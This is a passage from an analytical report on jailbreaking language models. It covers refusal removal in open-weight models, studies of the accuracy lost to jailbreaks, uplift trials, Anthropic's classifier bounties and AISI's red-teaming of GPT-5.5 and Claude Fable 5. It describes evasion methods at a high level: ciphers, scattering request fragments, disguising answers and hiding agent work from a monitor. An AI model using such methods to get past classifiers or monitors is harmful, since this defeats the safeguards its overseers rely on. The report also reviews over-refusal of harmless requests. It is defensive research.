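Removing a model's refusals raises *a*, the share of plain requests answered (see the first section), to nearly 1. Suppose the hosted version of a model answers none of 100 plain requests and 99 under a jailbreak, while an altered copy answers 99 when asked plainly. The jailbreak adds 99 answers on the hosted version but could add at most one on the copy. The copy's owner is limited by what the model knows and by any accuracy it lost in the alteration, so the rise from 0.3% to 99.4% on Kimi K3.1 Pro matters little to them in practice.

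Some closed models have offered a similar route, because their companies let customers train a version of them through a programming interface. FAR.AI's *Illusory Safety* (February 2025) found that this kind of training could make GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Pro and an open-weight DeepSeek model comply with harmful requests. Those models are now old. A company can also inspect customers' training data or withdraw the service, but it cannot do either for a copy on someone else's machine.

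Running a large model privately takes money. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, so even at one byte per parameter it needs 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. An organisation can rent the hardware, as CAISI did to run GLM-5.2, and a state weapons programme could certainly afford to. A person with little money or skill may find it easier to spend 15 minutes using a public jailbreak on the hosted version, so the gap between plain questions and jailbreaks still matters for that person. It also matters for closed models, some of which are much harder to break. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack in FAR.AI's July 2026 tests.

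Open weights also limit what a developer can do after someone finds a weakness. Mindgard first emailed Moonshot on 27 July 2026. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the same date as the one by which Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3's weights. Any fix that followed the September exchange could protect Moonshot's own service and later models, but not copies that people had already downloaded.

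The developer's main remaining option is to leave dangerous knowledge out before release. Moonshot tried this with K3.1 Pro by removing cyber-related data from its training. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, against 90.5% for a similar version without the risk-reduction measures. K3.1 Pro still did better than its predecessor. Nobody has independently verified the scores. The reduction is modest, but a jailbreak that gets past refusals cannot undo it, because the model would need more training to regain the missing skill.

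## Whether jailbroken answers are accurate

Enkrypt AI's role-play attack got the median model to give unsafe answers to 86% of requests, and FAR.AI's attacks got DeepSeek-V4-Pro to answer almost everything. Neither rate measures how many of the answers were correct. A jailbroken model can still give wrong, vague or empty answers, which help an attacker no more than a refusal would. In the notation of the first section, a jailbreak may raise *a*, the share of requests answered, while lowering *u*, the share of answers that are correct.

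In this section, *controlled information* means information that developers withhold. Most of the experiments used harmless questions instead, such as maths problems with known answers, because researchers can't safely check weapon instructions by following them.

### Empty answers that counted as successes

Doubts about accuracy began when Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) failed to reproduce a published result, as they report in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*. An earlier paper had claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 from simply translating requests into a rarely used language, and it included part of an answer that looked like instructions for a bomb. Souly, Lu and colleagues repeated the attack and read the complete answers. Most were vacuous or incoherent, and those about explosives contained nothing usable.

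Many researchers at the time counted any answer that wasn't an explicit refusal as a success. Souly and colleagues built a stricter automated grader, StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

Here *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A test of StrongREJECT compared the scores of several automated graders with the median ratings from five people on 1,361 answers. Searching an answer for refusal phrases overstated its harmfulness by an average of 0.48 on the 0-to-1 scale. StrongREJECT and the classifier from the HarmBench benchmark were each off by about 0.01. Success rates based only on the absence of a refusal therefore deserve little trust.

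Souly and colleagues also tested whether jailbreaks make answers worse. They applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse, so any change in its scores had to come from the quality of the answers. They then applied the same jailbreaks to harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to lower the quality of the answers most.

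An attacker who tried all 37 jailbreaks on every request and kept the best answer would still have scored between 0.95 and 0.99, depending on the model. But the attacker would have to recognise the best answer, which is easy for a specialist and hard for a novice. StrongREJECT doesn't fully solve this problem either, because it rates whether an answer is convincing, and a convincing answer can be wrong.

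### How researchers measure the jailbreak tax

In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested the accuracy of jailbroken answers using harmless questions that have a single correct answer, including 1,000 school maths problems and 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity. They made models refuse these questions, used eight kinds of jailbreak to get past the refusals, and checked the answers.

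The researchers made the model refuse in one of three ways: they told it in its standing instructions not to discuss the topic, trained it further on examples of refusals, or reworded maths problems to involve bombs or drugs instead of everyday objects. The rewording triggered the model's existing safety training without changing the arithmetic. They also made a version about unicorns and magic potions to check whether strange wording alone caused errors.

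The measure compares two accuracy rates. *BaseUtil* is the share of questions that the original model answers correctly, before anyone makes it refuse. *JailUtil* is the share of jailbroken answers that are correct, leaving out the questions that the model still refused. The jailbreak tax is the fraction of accuracy lost:

**JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) ÷ BaseUtil**

Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, normally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems. A jailbreak tax of 92%, the highest that Nikolić and colleagues report, would reduce that to about 7.5%. If the accuracy of the model's plain answers equals BaseUtil, then u′ ÷ u, the factor for the change in accuracy in the formula for an attack's gain, equals 1 − JTax.

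The loss of accuracy varied greatly between attacks. It was largest when a second language model repeatedly rewrote the question until the target model answered. Retraining the target model to answer again, or filling the prompt with many examples of answered questions, barely reduced accuracy. Making the model refuse had therefore left its knowledge intact, and the losses came from particular attacks.

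An attack's success rate did not predict how much the attack reduced accuracy. Some attacks that got past refusals about equally often had very different effects on accuracy. The many-examples attack reduced accuracy only a little, and in one test it overcame fewer than 20% of the refusals on biosecurity questions.

Most attacks reduced accuracy about as much in the Llama model with 405 billion parameters as in those with 8 and 70 billion. Harder questions did not consistently lead to larger losses, and the rewriting attacks reduced accuracy more on school maths than on competition problems. Against Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, some of the rewriting attacks got an answer more than 99% of the time but reduced its accuracy by up to 26%.

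These attacks had nevertheless scored well in the StrongREJECT tests, probably because rewriting damages a broad request less than an exact one. If the rewriting drops a number from a maths problem, the answer will be wrong, but a general request for advice can lose a detail and still produce a specific, convincing answer. Engineering questions about weapons often depend on exact figures, so in this respect they are more like the maths problems.

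The multiple-choice format probably makes the damage look smaller than it is, because a model that guesses at random among four options still gets 25% right. Llama 3.1 70B normally got 79.2% of the biosecurity questions right, so if a jailbreak wiped out all its knowledge and left it guessing, the measured tax would be only 68%.

### Newer Claude models keep most of their accuracy

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers repeated the measurement on newer models and found much smaller losses. They applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models. Most came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and the rest from published research. Nineteen disguised the text with a cipher, and the other nine used methods such as role-play. Each was a fixed template into which the researchers inserted questions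 from five science benchmarks.

On average, Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy. Opus 4.6, the most capable, lost 7.7% with its thinking time set to the maximum. The following table compares their losses, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Benchmark | Haiku 4.5, normal and jailbroken | Loss | Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking, normal and jailbroken | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
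| Graduate-level science | 64.6%, 39.1% | 39% | 92.4%, 87.3% | 6% |
| Biosecurity knowledge | 82.2%, 55.1% | 33% | 89.9%, 87.8% | 2% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 47.9%, 32.7% | 32% | 71.9%, 67.4% | 6% |
| Laboratory protocols | 53.7%, 37.5% | 30% | 66.7%, 66.7% | 0% |
| DNA cloning problems | 57.6%, 39.7% | 31% | 97.0%, 73.2% | 25% |

The cloning problems account for nearly two-thirds of Opus 4.6's average loss of 7.7%. On the other four benchmarks, it lost an average of about 3.5%. A more capable model doesn't always lose a smaller fraction of its score, since Opus 4.5 lost only 17% on the cloning problems, less than Opus 4.6 did. But Opus 4.5 started from a lower normal score of 75.8% and got fewer problems right under attack.

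Zhu and colleagues found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy less on recall than on reasoning. They estimated how much reasoning a benchmark needs by comparing the models' scores when asked for an immediate answer with their best scores when allowed to reason first. Reasoning added about 1 percentage point on biosecurity knowledge and 25 on graduate-level science. Across all the models, jailbreaks removed 12.0% of accuracy on biosecurity knowledge and 21.8% on graduate-level science. The researchers treat this pattern as suggestive because they had only five benchmarks, which also differ in subject and length.

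Small models lost so much accuracy partly because they could not read the disguised questions. In a check of three models' answers to the graduate-level questions, success at decoding correlated strongly with correct answers, and Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Wei and colleagues had identified this decoding ability as a weakness of capable models, but it thus also makes their jailbroken answers more accurate. Models also tended to lose more accuracy when a jailbreak added more text.

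Jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking scored higher than Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak on all five benchmarks. An attacker may therefore get better answers from a strong model that needs a jailbreak than from a weaker one that doesn't, even though the jailbreak lowers the strong model's scores.

### Why the two studies differ

Differences between the attacks probably explain much of the disagreement. A fixed template normally keeps the whole question, even if it encodes the question or surrounds it with other text, so a more capable model can recover it. A rewriting attack can drop part of the question, such as a number, which even a larger model cannot restore. This would explain why the tax fell with capability in Anthropic's tests but not in the Llama tests.

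The three Llama models belonged to one generation and differed mainly in size, while the Claude models covered several releases and included one configuration with extended thinking. Anthropic's researchers also tried ten ways of asking each question, such as telling the model to decode the text first, and kept the best score for each jailbreak and benchmark. They did the same for the normal scores, so the comparison is fair. However, the results show how well a jailbreak works for an attacker who has found the best way to ask.

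The difference in how the two studies scored refusals does not explain why Anthropic's losses were smaller. Zhu and colleagues calculated accuracy over every question in a benchmark, so a refusal counted as a failure, whereas Nikolić and colleagues left refusals out. Counting refusals as failures could only have made Anthropic's losses look larger.

The low figure of 7.7% comes from one company's models. FAR.AI's similar result for DeepSeek-V4-Pro suggests that it isn't unique to Claude, but in CAISI's test of GLM-5.2, jailbreaks often made answers less detailed. Anthropic has an interest in how people see its products, but this result doesn't make its safeguards look good, and its researchers advise developers not to count on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

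Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not get past Anthropic's current classifiers, so the attacks that reduce accuracy only slightly would often fail in practice. One exception is an automated attack that got past the classifiers and reduced Opus 4.6's accuracy by only 2% at maximum thinking.

The questions were also easier than a real attacker's task, because picking the right option from a list is much simpler than writing a complete procedure. Under some of the ten prompting methods, the model received the options in plain text after it had reasoned about the disguised question. The researchers assume, but did not test, that losses in accuracy on harmless biology questions carry over to harmful ones.

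Scores dropped much more in a preliminary experiment with longer tasks. The researchers used a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training as an agent that searched the web, delegated work to copies of itself and wrote up a result. Under nine of the jailbreaks, its average score across 30 biology tasks fell by 40%, compared with 8–15% for Opus 4.6 on the single questions. Individual drops ranged from 1.7% to 75.6%. The ciphers were supposed to hide the whole process from a monitor, but the agent often returned to plain text, so the 40% is not a reliable estimate for an attack that stays hidden. A better-adapted attack might also lower scores less.

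A small loss of accuracy on single questions can become a large one over a long task. If a model would normally get all ten steps of a procedure right, and a jailbreak gives each step an independent 7.7% chance of being wrong, all ten will be right only about 45% of the time. The real figure may differ because steps are not independent and a competent user would catch some mistakes.

### How large a tax cancels the gain

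An illustration that mixes studies shows how much the tax matters. Enkrypt's median rates were 33.8% for direct requests and 86.0% under role-play. Suppose that one model has both rates and that all its plain answers are correct. Out of 100 requests, plain questions then yield 33.8 correct answers, and jailbreaks yield 86.0 × (1 − JTax). Jailbreaks come out ahead only if

JTax < 1 − 33.8 ÷ 86.0 = 0.607

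or about 61%. The table applies taxes from the other two studies. It also includes an attacker who asks plainly first and uses the jailbreak only after a refusal. Under these rates, the jailbreak must unlock at least 52.2 of the refused requests, so the last column gives a minimum.

| Tax | Source of the tax | Correct answers if the attacker jailbreaks every request | Gain over plain questions | Minimum gain if the attacker asks plainly first |
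|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.7% | Zhu and colleagues, Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking | 79.4 | 2.35 times | 2.4 times |
| 33.1% | Zhu and colleagues, Haiku 4.5 | 57.5 | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 40% | Zhu and colleagues, preliminary agent test | 51.6 | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |
| 92% | Nikolić and colleagues, worst case | 6.9 | 0.2 times | 1.1 times |

Depending on the jailbreak tax (the share of a model's accuracy lost to the jailbreak), the same jailbreak could more than double the number of correct answers an attacker gets or cut it by four-fifths. An attacker who asks plainly first won't end up with fewer correct answers, because they use the jailbreak only on requests that would otherwise have failed. At a tax of 92%, though, the jailbreak would add about 4 correct answers and 48 wrong ones, and someone who couldn't tell them apart might be worse off than with a refusal.

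The first section gave the break-even loss for an attack that removes every refusal. If an attack removes only some refusals, the break-even loss is 1 − a ÷ a′, where a is the share of questions answered when asked plainly and a′ is the share answered under attack. At the rates reported earlier, it is about 80% for Llama 4 Maverick, at most about 7% for Mistral Small and more than 99% for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

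These calculations assume that jailbreaks reduce accuracy on every forbidden request by as much as they do on exam questions. The loss may be larger if the refused requests are harder or need more reasoning.

### Whether correct answers add to a web search

A correct answer is of little use to an attacker who could have found it online in a few minutes. For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues chose requests for which a person with internet access could write a high-quality answer within an hour, partly so that publishing a model's answers would not create a new danger. A jailbreak could therefore get a perfect score on StrongREJECT while saving an attacker at most an hour of work per question.

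Experiments that compare people with and without AI models can measure what the models add. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest published laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, they randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The participants worked for eight weeks on five tasks that together represented a virology workflow.

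Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with the models also tended to get further through the steps.

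The researchers ran the models without safety classifiers, so those filters cannot explain the small effect. The models still had their refusal training, however, and the trial did not compare plain questions with jailbreaks. On one task the models often gave incorrect DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because handling living cells is easier to learn from a video than from text. A jailbreak that removed the remaining refusals would not have fixed either problem.

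On computer-based tasks, AI models helped novices much more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for some problems. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%, an increase of about 3.4 times. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, novices with AI models did better than experts without them.

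Among participants who used the models, 89.6% gave no sign of difficulty getting past the safeguards. Some may have met refusals without mentioning it, but the result still suggests that safeguards seldom kept these novices from getting answers, which would leave little for a jailbreak to add. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so many participants failed to get, or to trust, the best answers the models could give.

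One exception was a long virology task for which Zhang and colleagues gave both groups the key published paper. The models brought no measurable benefit there, with average scores of 0.534 with AI models and 0.582 without. This result is harder to interpret because part of the instructions was omitted and the models sometimes refused to answer, but the researchers think the models helped on other tasks partly by replacing a literature search. If so, the models would add less for someone who already has the right document, as a state weapons programme often would.

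In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), Amazon compared an unreleased model with web search across chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. The 527 participants, who had no expert training, wrote plans on paper. Some used only a search engine, some used the model from the start, and some began with the search engine and revised their plans with the model a day later. Specialists then graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model.

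Gupta and colleagues required a statistically significant improvement of at least 10% of a grading scale for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this threshold. Amazon then retrained the model and updated its content filters, and reports that the model no longer exceeded the threshold in a follow-up test. Nobody carried out the plans, so the grades are specialists' predictions of whether the plans would have worked.

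Specialists rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 69% of the chemical plans and 68% of the radiological plans. The model made a material difference to the radiological plans, but it did not improve the chemical plans enough over web search to meet the standard. A test that graded only the answers would have rated the two subjects about equally, despite this difference in what the model added.

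None of these three studies compared a group that asked plainly with a group that used jailbreaks, so they measure what AI models add to a search, not what jailbreaks add to plain questions. The comparison with search also matters for export law, because the EAR exempts published information. Searching for each extra answer from a jailbreak would show which ones could count as controlled under those rules.

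## Attacks on models guarded by dedicated classifiers

Many of the models in the earlier tests had refusal training but no filters. Anthropic and OpenAI now guard their most capable models with separate classifiers. Tests of these classifiers are the best evidence against the Law Reform Institute's prediction that jailbreaks would extract "far more" than plain questions. In this section, *controlled information* means information that developers withhold, although the US government also classifies some of the nuclear information.

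### How a classifier learns from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds its filters. The researchers first write a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of what the model may and may not discuss. For chemical weapons, it permits explanations of school chemistry and forbids help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training then writes many examples of permitted and forbidden requests and answers. The researchers translate and paraphrase these examples and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks, while another model invents new attacks. They train the classifiers on all of this and a stock of harmless text. If a new danger appears, they can change the rules and generate new examples.

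One classifier checks the prompt. Another checks the answer as the model writes it, estimating after each word fragment how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. The system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold.

An attacker therefore has to get the request past the first classifier, make the model comply and get the answer past the second classifier. The classifiers run separately from the model, so overcoming its refusals does not disable them, as Anthropic stressed in a statement reported by SecurityWeek. An attacker who disguises the text has to make it obscure enough for the classifiers to miss but clear enough for the model to follow.

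Sharma and colleagues measured the effect of each safeguard by re-running a random tenth of the prompts from a red-teaming programme. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safeguards and 14% against one with refusal training. Adding an input classifier cut this to 2%, and then adding an output classifier cut it to 0.5%. Even the unprotected model gave few harmful answers, probably because the attackers had changed the meaning of many questions while trying to get them past the safeguards. Most of the prompts were failed attacks on similar classifiers, so the sample favours the defence. Still, refusal training stopped only about one in eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and the classifiers stopped nearly all the rest.

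### Anthropic's tests in 2025

Anthropic first offered bounties of up to $15,000 for breaking a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 183 active participants had two months to find a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of one from a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

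None of the 113 reports participants submitted answered all ten questions, though nine answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five, and the most successful participant reached six by combining several reports. Many of the high scores overstated how useful the answers were, because participants had asked harmless-sounding versions of the questions or gotten the model to give very long answers that happened to match the grader's checklist.

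Missing answers add up over a long procedure, as small losses of accuracy do. At the best participant's rate of 60%, the chance of getting detailed answers for all ten steps of a procedure is about 0.6%, assuming the steps are independent. A real attacker could keep working on the missing steps or fill them in from books, so this calculation probably overstates the safeguard's protection.

The prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat site, which made it unusable as a product. The company then built a lighter version limited to chemical weapons and tested it on 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post accompanying the paper, reports that 86% of these worked on the model alone and 4.4% on the guarded model. This is the strongest evidence that safeguards reduce what jailbreaks can extract. Even if the guarded model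 answered no plain requests, these jailbreaks would get only about four more answers per hundred attempts.

People soon found a way past a system that had resisted automated attacks, as they had with the defences in Scale AI's study. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a guarded model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four $55,000 in total.

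The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned from an automatic grader whether an answer had enough detail, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal use it could investigate people who repeatedly triggered them and fix the weakness.

### The January 2026 version

Further testing found two general weaknesses in the 2025 design. Attackers could scatter pieces of a forbidden request through harmless text, or have the model disguise its answer so that a classifier reading only the answer would not recognise it. In response, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt.

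The exchange classifier worked better but took more compute to run, so a *probe* screens the traffic first. The probe is a simple formula applied to the guarded model's internal activity while it writes. It uses almost no compute and sends about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, after which the system combines the two scores. The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so an attack that gets past one is less likely to get past the other.

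Anthropic again paid people to attack each design, this time by trying to get answers to eight CBRN questions. In the table, a high-risk jailbreak is one that got the model to answer at least six of them with half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Of these, answered all eight | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design, updated | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
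| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier (final version) | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, and the one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the final version is the most robust of the four. The evidence points that way, but the number of jailbreaks is small. If the final version were as weak as the 2025 design and the attackers were equally skilled, 198,000 attempts would have about a 12% chance of producing at most one high-risk jailbreak, and about a 32% chance of producing none that answered all eight questions.

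The claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak also depends on a strict definition. Cunningham and colleagues describe universal jailbreaks as those that work consistently on a majority of the target questions, but their reported result counts only jailbreaks that worked on all eight. Somebody did find one that worked on six or seven. Simon Willison, a software developer, raised this objection to the first bounty in 2025, arguing that a jailbreak that worked on some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps.

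According to a footnote in the paper, bounty participants found no universal jailbreak for the two classifiers in sequence, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found several, with substantial effort and automated tools. The absence of universal jailbreaks in a bounty is therefore weak evidence about what the best attackers can do.

### A classifier for nuclear weapons

The clearest safeguard on a defence topic is a nuclear classifier that Anthropic announced in August 2025. Anthropic built it with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US Energy Department agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), the difficulty is telling a legitimate researcher from someone who wants to build a bomb.

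According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. They then listed signs that distinguish conversations about developing weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list at a classification level that let them share it. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. The agency could not reveal secrets and the company wanted to protect its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented prompts. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons* puts the number of prompts at more than 300. The agency checked that the classifier's labels were right.

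The classifier detected 94.8% of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms on the harmless ones, and labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. These figures imply that roughly 73% of the prompts were concerning, since missing 5.2% of them produced an overall error rate of 3.8%. A set of 300 would then contain only about 80 harmless prompts, and zero false alarms in 80 is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 4%.

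When dangerous conversations are rare, even a low false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections. Suppose 1 in 1,000 nuclear conversations concerns building a weapon and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. Among 100,000 conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and flag 999 harmless ones. In real use, the classifier wrongly flagged some conversations, including ones about news from the Middle East. A second system that summarises several flagged conversations together identified these as harmless.

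Anthropic deployed the classifier as an experiment to monitor part of Claude's traffic. The 94.8% is a detection rate on clear-cut invented examples, so it doesn't measure the share of jailbreaks that the classifier would stop. The deployed classifier caught test prompts from Anthropic red-teamers who did not know it was running, which is some evidence that it works outside the laboratory.

The method is more relevant to the Law Reform Institute's concern than the score. A specialist needs hours to decide whether one answer is export-controlled, but here an agency with secret knowledge described the warning signs in advance, so a classifier could apply them in real time. The State Department could in principle do the same for missile guidance or radar. The task would probably be harder, because the classifier recognises what a conversation is about and what the user seems to want, and an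 engineer's question about a guidance component may not reveal either.

### What the UK AI Security Institute broke

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has succeeded faster than Anthropic's bounty participants. Its best-documented results concern cyberattacks.

OpenAI describes one such attack in the system card for GPT-5.5, the safety document it published with the model in April 2026. GPT-5.5 has two layers of monitoring outside the model. A fast classifier detects whether a conversation is about cybersecurity, and a slower one then checks the answer against a list of threats. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI gave them, including in longer tasks where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI changed the safeguards afterwards, but AISI couldn't check whether the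 final safeguards worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

The results for biology in the same document are better. Expert red-teamers also got past GPT-5.5's refusals there, but the outside classifier identified the serious jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that the released version blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its own biology and cyber campaigns. This shows that OpenAI had fixed the known weaknesses, which is easier than stopping a new attack.

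Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has a probe and a classifier like those of Cunningham and colleagues. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), when these safeguards flag a cyber request, an older and less capable model, Opus 4.8, usually answers instead of Fable 5. On a benchmark of undisguised hacking tasks, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, so plain requests for this kind of help almost always failed. However, they took an average of 27 turns to flag a run, and a model can do some useful work in that time.

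AISI's red-teamers took a few hours to find a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single questions on topics such as finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, they could sometimes get the model through several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably make it complete long tasks. AISI did not call this jailbreak universal, and was still working on the attack when Anthropic released the model.

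Anthropic expects its cyber safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. They fell well short of that on single questions but were still mostly holding on long tasks when AISI reported. Long tasks probably matter more for cyberattacks, but someone who wants a technical specification may need only a few good answers.

The times don't show whether GPT-5.5 or Fable 5 is harder to break. AISI warned that its Fable 5 results were interim and that it had spent part of the time adapting its methods to long agent tasks. The times also aren't directly comparable to the 1,736 hours in Anthropic's bounty, which covered CBRN weapons and had different participants. Cybersecurity may also be harder to guard, because defenders ask many of the same questions as attackers and developers want their models to keep answering defenders.

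CBRN safeguards have also failed against strong attackers. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, the automated attack from the previous section got 92% to 100% of a small set of harmful biology requests past Anthropic's deployed classifiers.

### The attacker's cost

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Testing only whether experts can break a system will therefore nearly always give the same result. AISI also measured how long jailbreaking took, and found that one model took experts 40 times as long as another released six months earlier. The comparison applies only to certain kinds of malicious request, and AISI notes that safeguards vary a great deal between models.

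Hours are the simplest measure of effort, but how much they matter depends on the attacker. The 1,736 hours in Anthropic's bounty are about one person's working year, which would deter most individuals, but a state weapons programme could easily pay for it. The first bounty paid $95,000 for an estimated 4,720 hours, or about $20 an hour, so it may not have attracted the people a state would hire. Experts' hours also don't show how long a novice would need.

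Detection adds a cost that most tests leave out. OpenAI can respond to suspicious accounts by monitoring them more closely, restricting what they can do, or suspending or banning them. To see the effect, suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that each failure leads to a ban with probability q. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × q)

In the 2025 agent competition described earlier, 3.4% of attempts succeeded. If 5% of failures led to a ban, an attacker with that success rate would succeed on about 41% of accounts, and so would need between two and three accounts on average. If stronger safeguards cut the success rate to 0.1%, the attacker would need about 51 accounts. These figures are only illustrative, because the 5% is invented and real attackers can practise on other models first. Bans and classifiers still reinforce each other, because each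 extra failed attempt is another chance of being caught. How much this hinders attackers depends on how easily a banned user can open a new account.

A universal jailbreak works on many questions, so the attacker doesn't have to start over for each one. Six hours of work that yields 60 answers averages six minutes per answer, and anyone the attacker shares the jailbreak with has almost no work to do. FAR.AI, for example, reused an old public jailbreak on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The time to the first success is therefore a good measure of security only if the developer finds and fixes the weakness before the jailbreak spreads.

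CNAS proposes judging a jailbreak on four criteria: how many kinds of request it works on, whether it extends to long agent tasks, how dangerous the unlocked material is, and how many people can obtain the jailbreak. CNAS made this proposal after a disputed report of a Fable 5 jailbreak led the US government to restrict access to the model. AISI's GPT-5.5 jailbreak ranked high on the first two criteria, but only a small team of government experts had it.

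Attackers can also use open-weight models that don't refuse, so classifiers protect only the information that the best closed models can supply and open-weight ones can't, such as reliable help with the hardest problems.

### Harmless requests refused

Anthropic reported that refusals of ordinary traffic fell from about 44% with the prototype to 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, with the January 2026 version. The refusal rate also depends on how much a classifier covers. Sharma and colleagues' improved method added 0.38 percentage points to refusals when the rules covered only chemical weapons, and refused about 1.74% of traffic with the broader CBRN rules.

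Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, but this exaggerates how much the new design improved the rate. When they rebuilt the 2025 design with updated training and thresholds, its refusal rate was only 0.073%. The reduction in computing power was larger, since the final version's classifiers used 3.5% as much as the rebuilt ones.

Average refusal rates over all traffic conceal which users are refused. Most people never ask about pathogens or toxic chemicals. If 1% of requests concerned these subjects, and every refusal were of a harmless request among them, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that 5% of requests on these subjects were refused. Two findings suggest that refusals are concentrated in this way. Sharma and colleagues found that refusals increased more noticeably for chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues' probe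 flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their classifier did.

Anthropic accepted more false alarms with Fable 5. CNAS quotes the company as saying it "deliberately" tuned the safeguards to be cautious, knowing they would sometimes block harmless requests. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, so the user still gets an answer, though possibly a worse one.

Refusal training involves a similar trade-off. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions on the company's chat site improved the results.

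OpenAI tries to avoid the compromise with its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives verified security professionals help that the public version blocks. They can ask plainly for sensitive technical work that an outsider would need a jailbreak to get. An attacker may then find it easier to pose as a security professional, or to take over a verified account, than to defeat the classifiers.

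## The Claude Fable 5 jailbreak report and the US export order of June 2026

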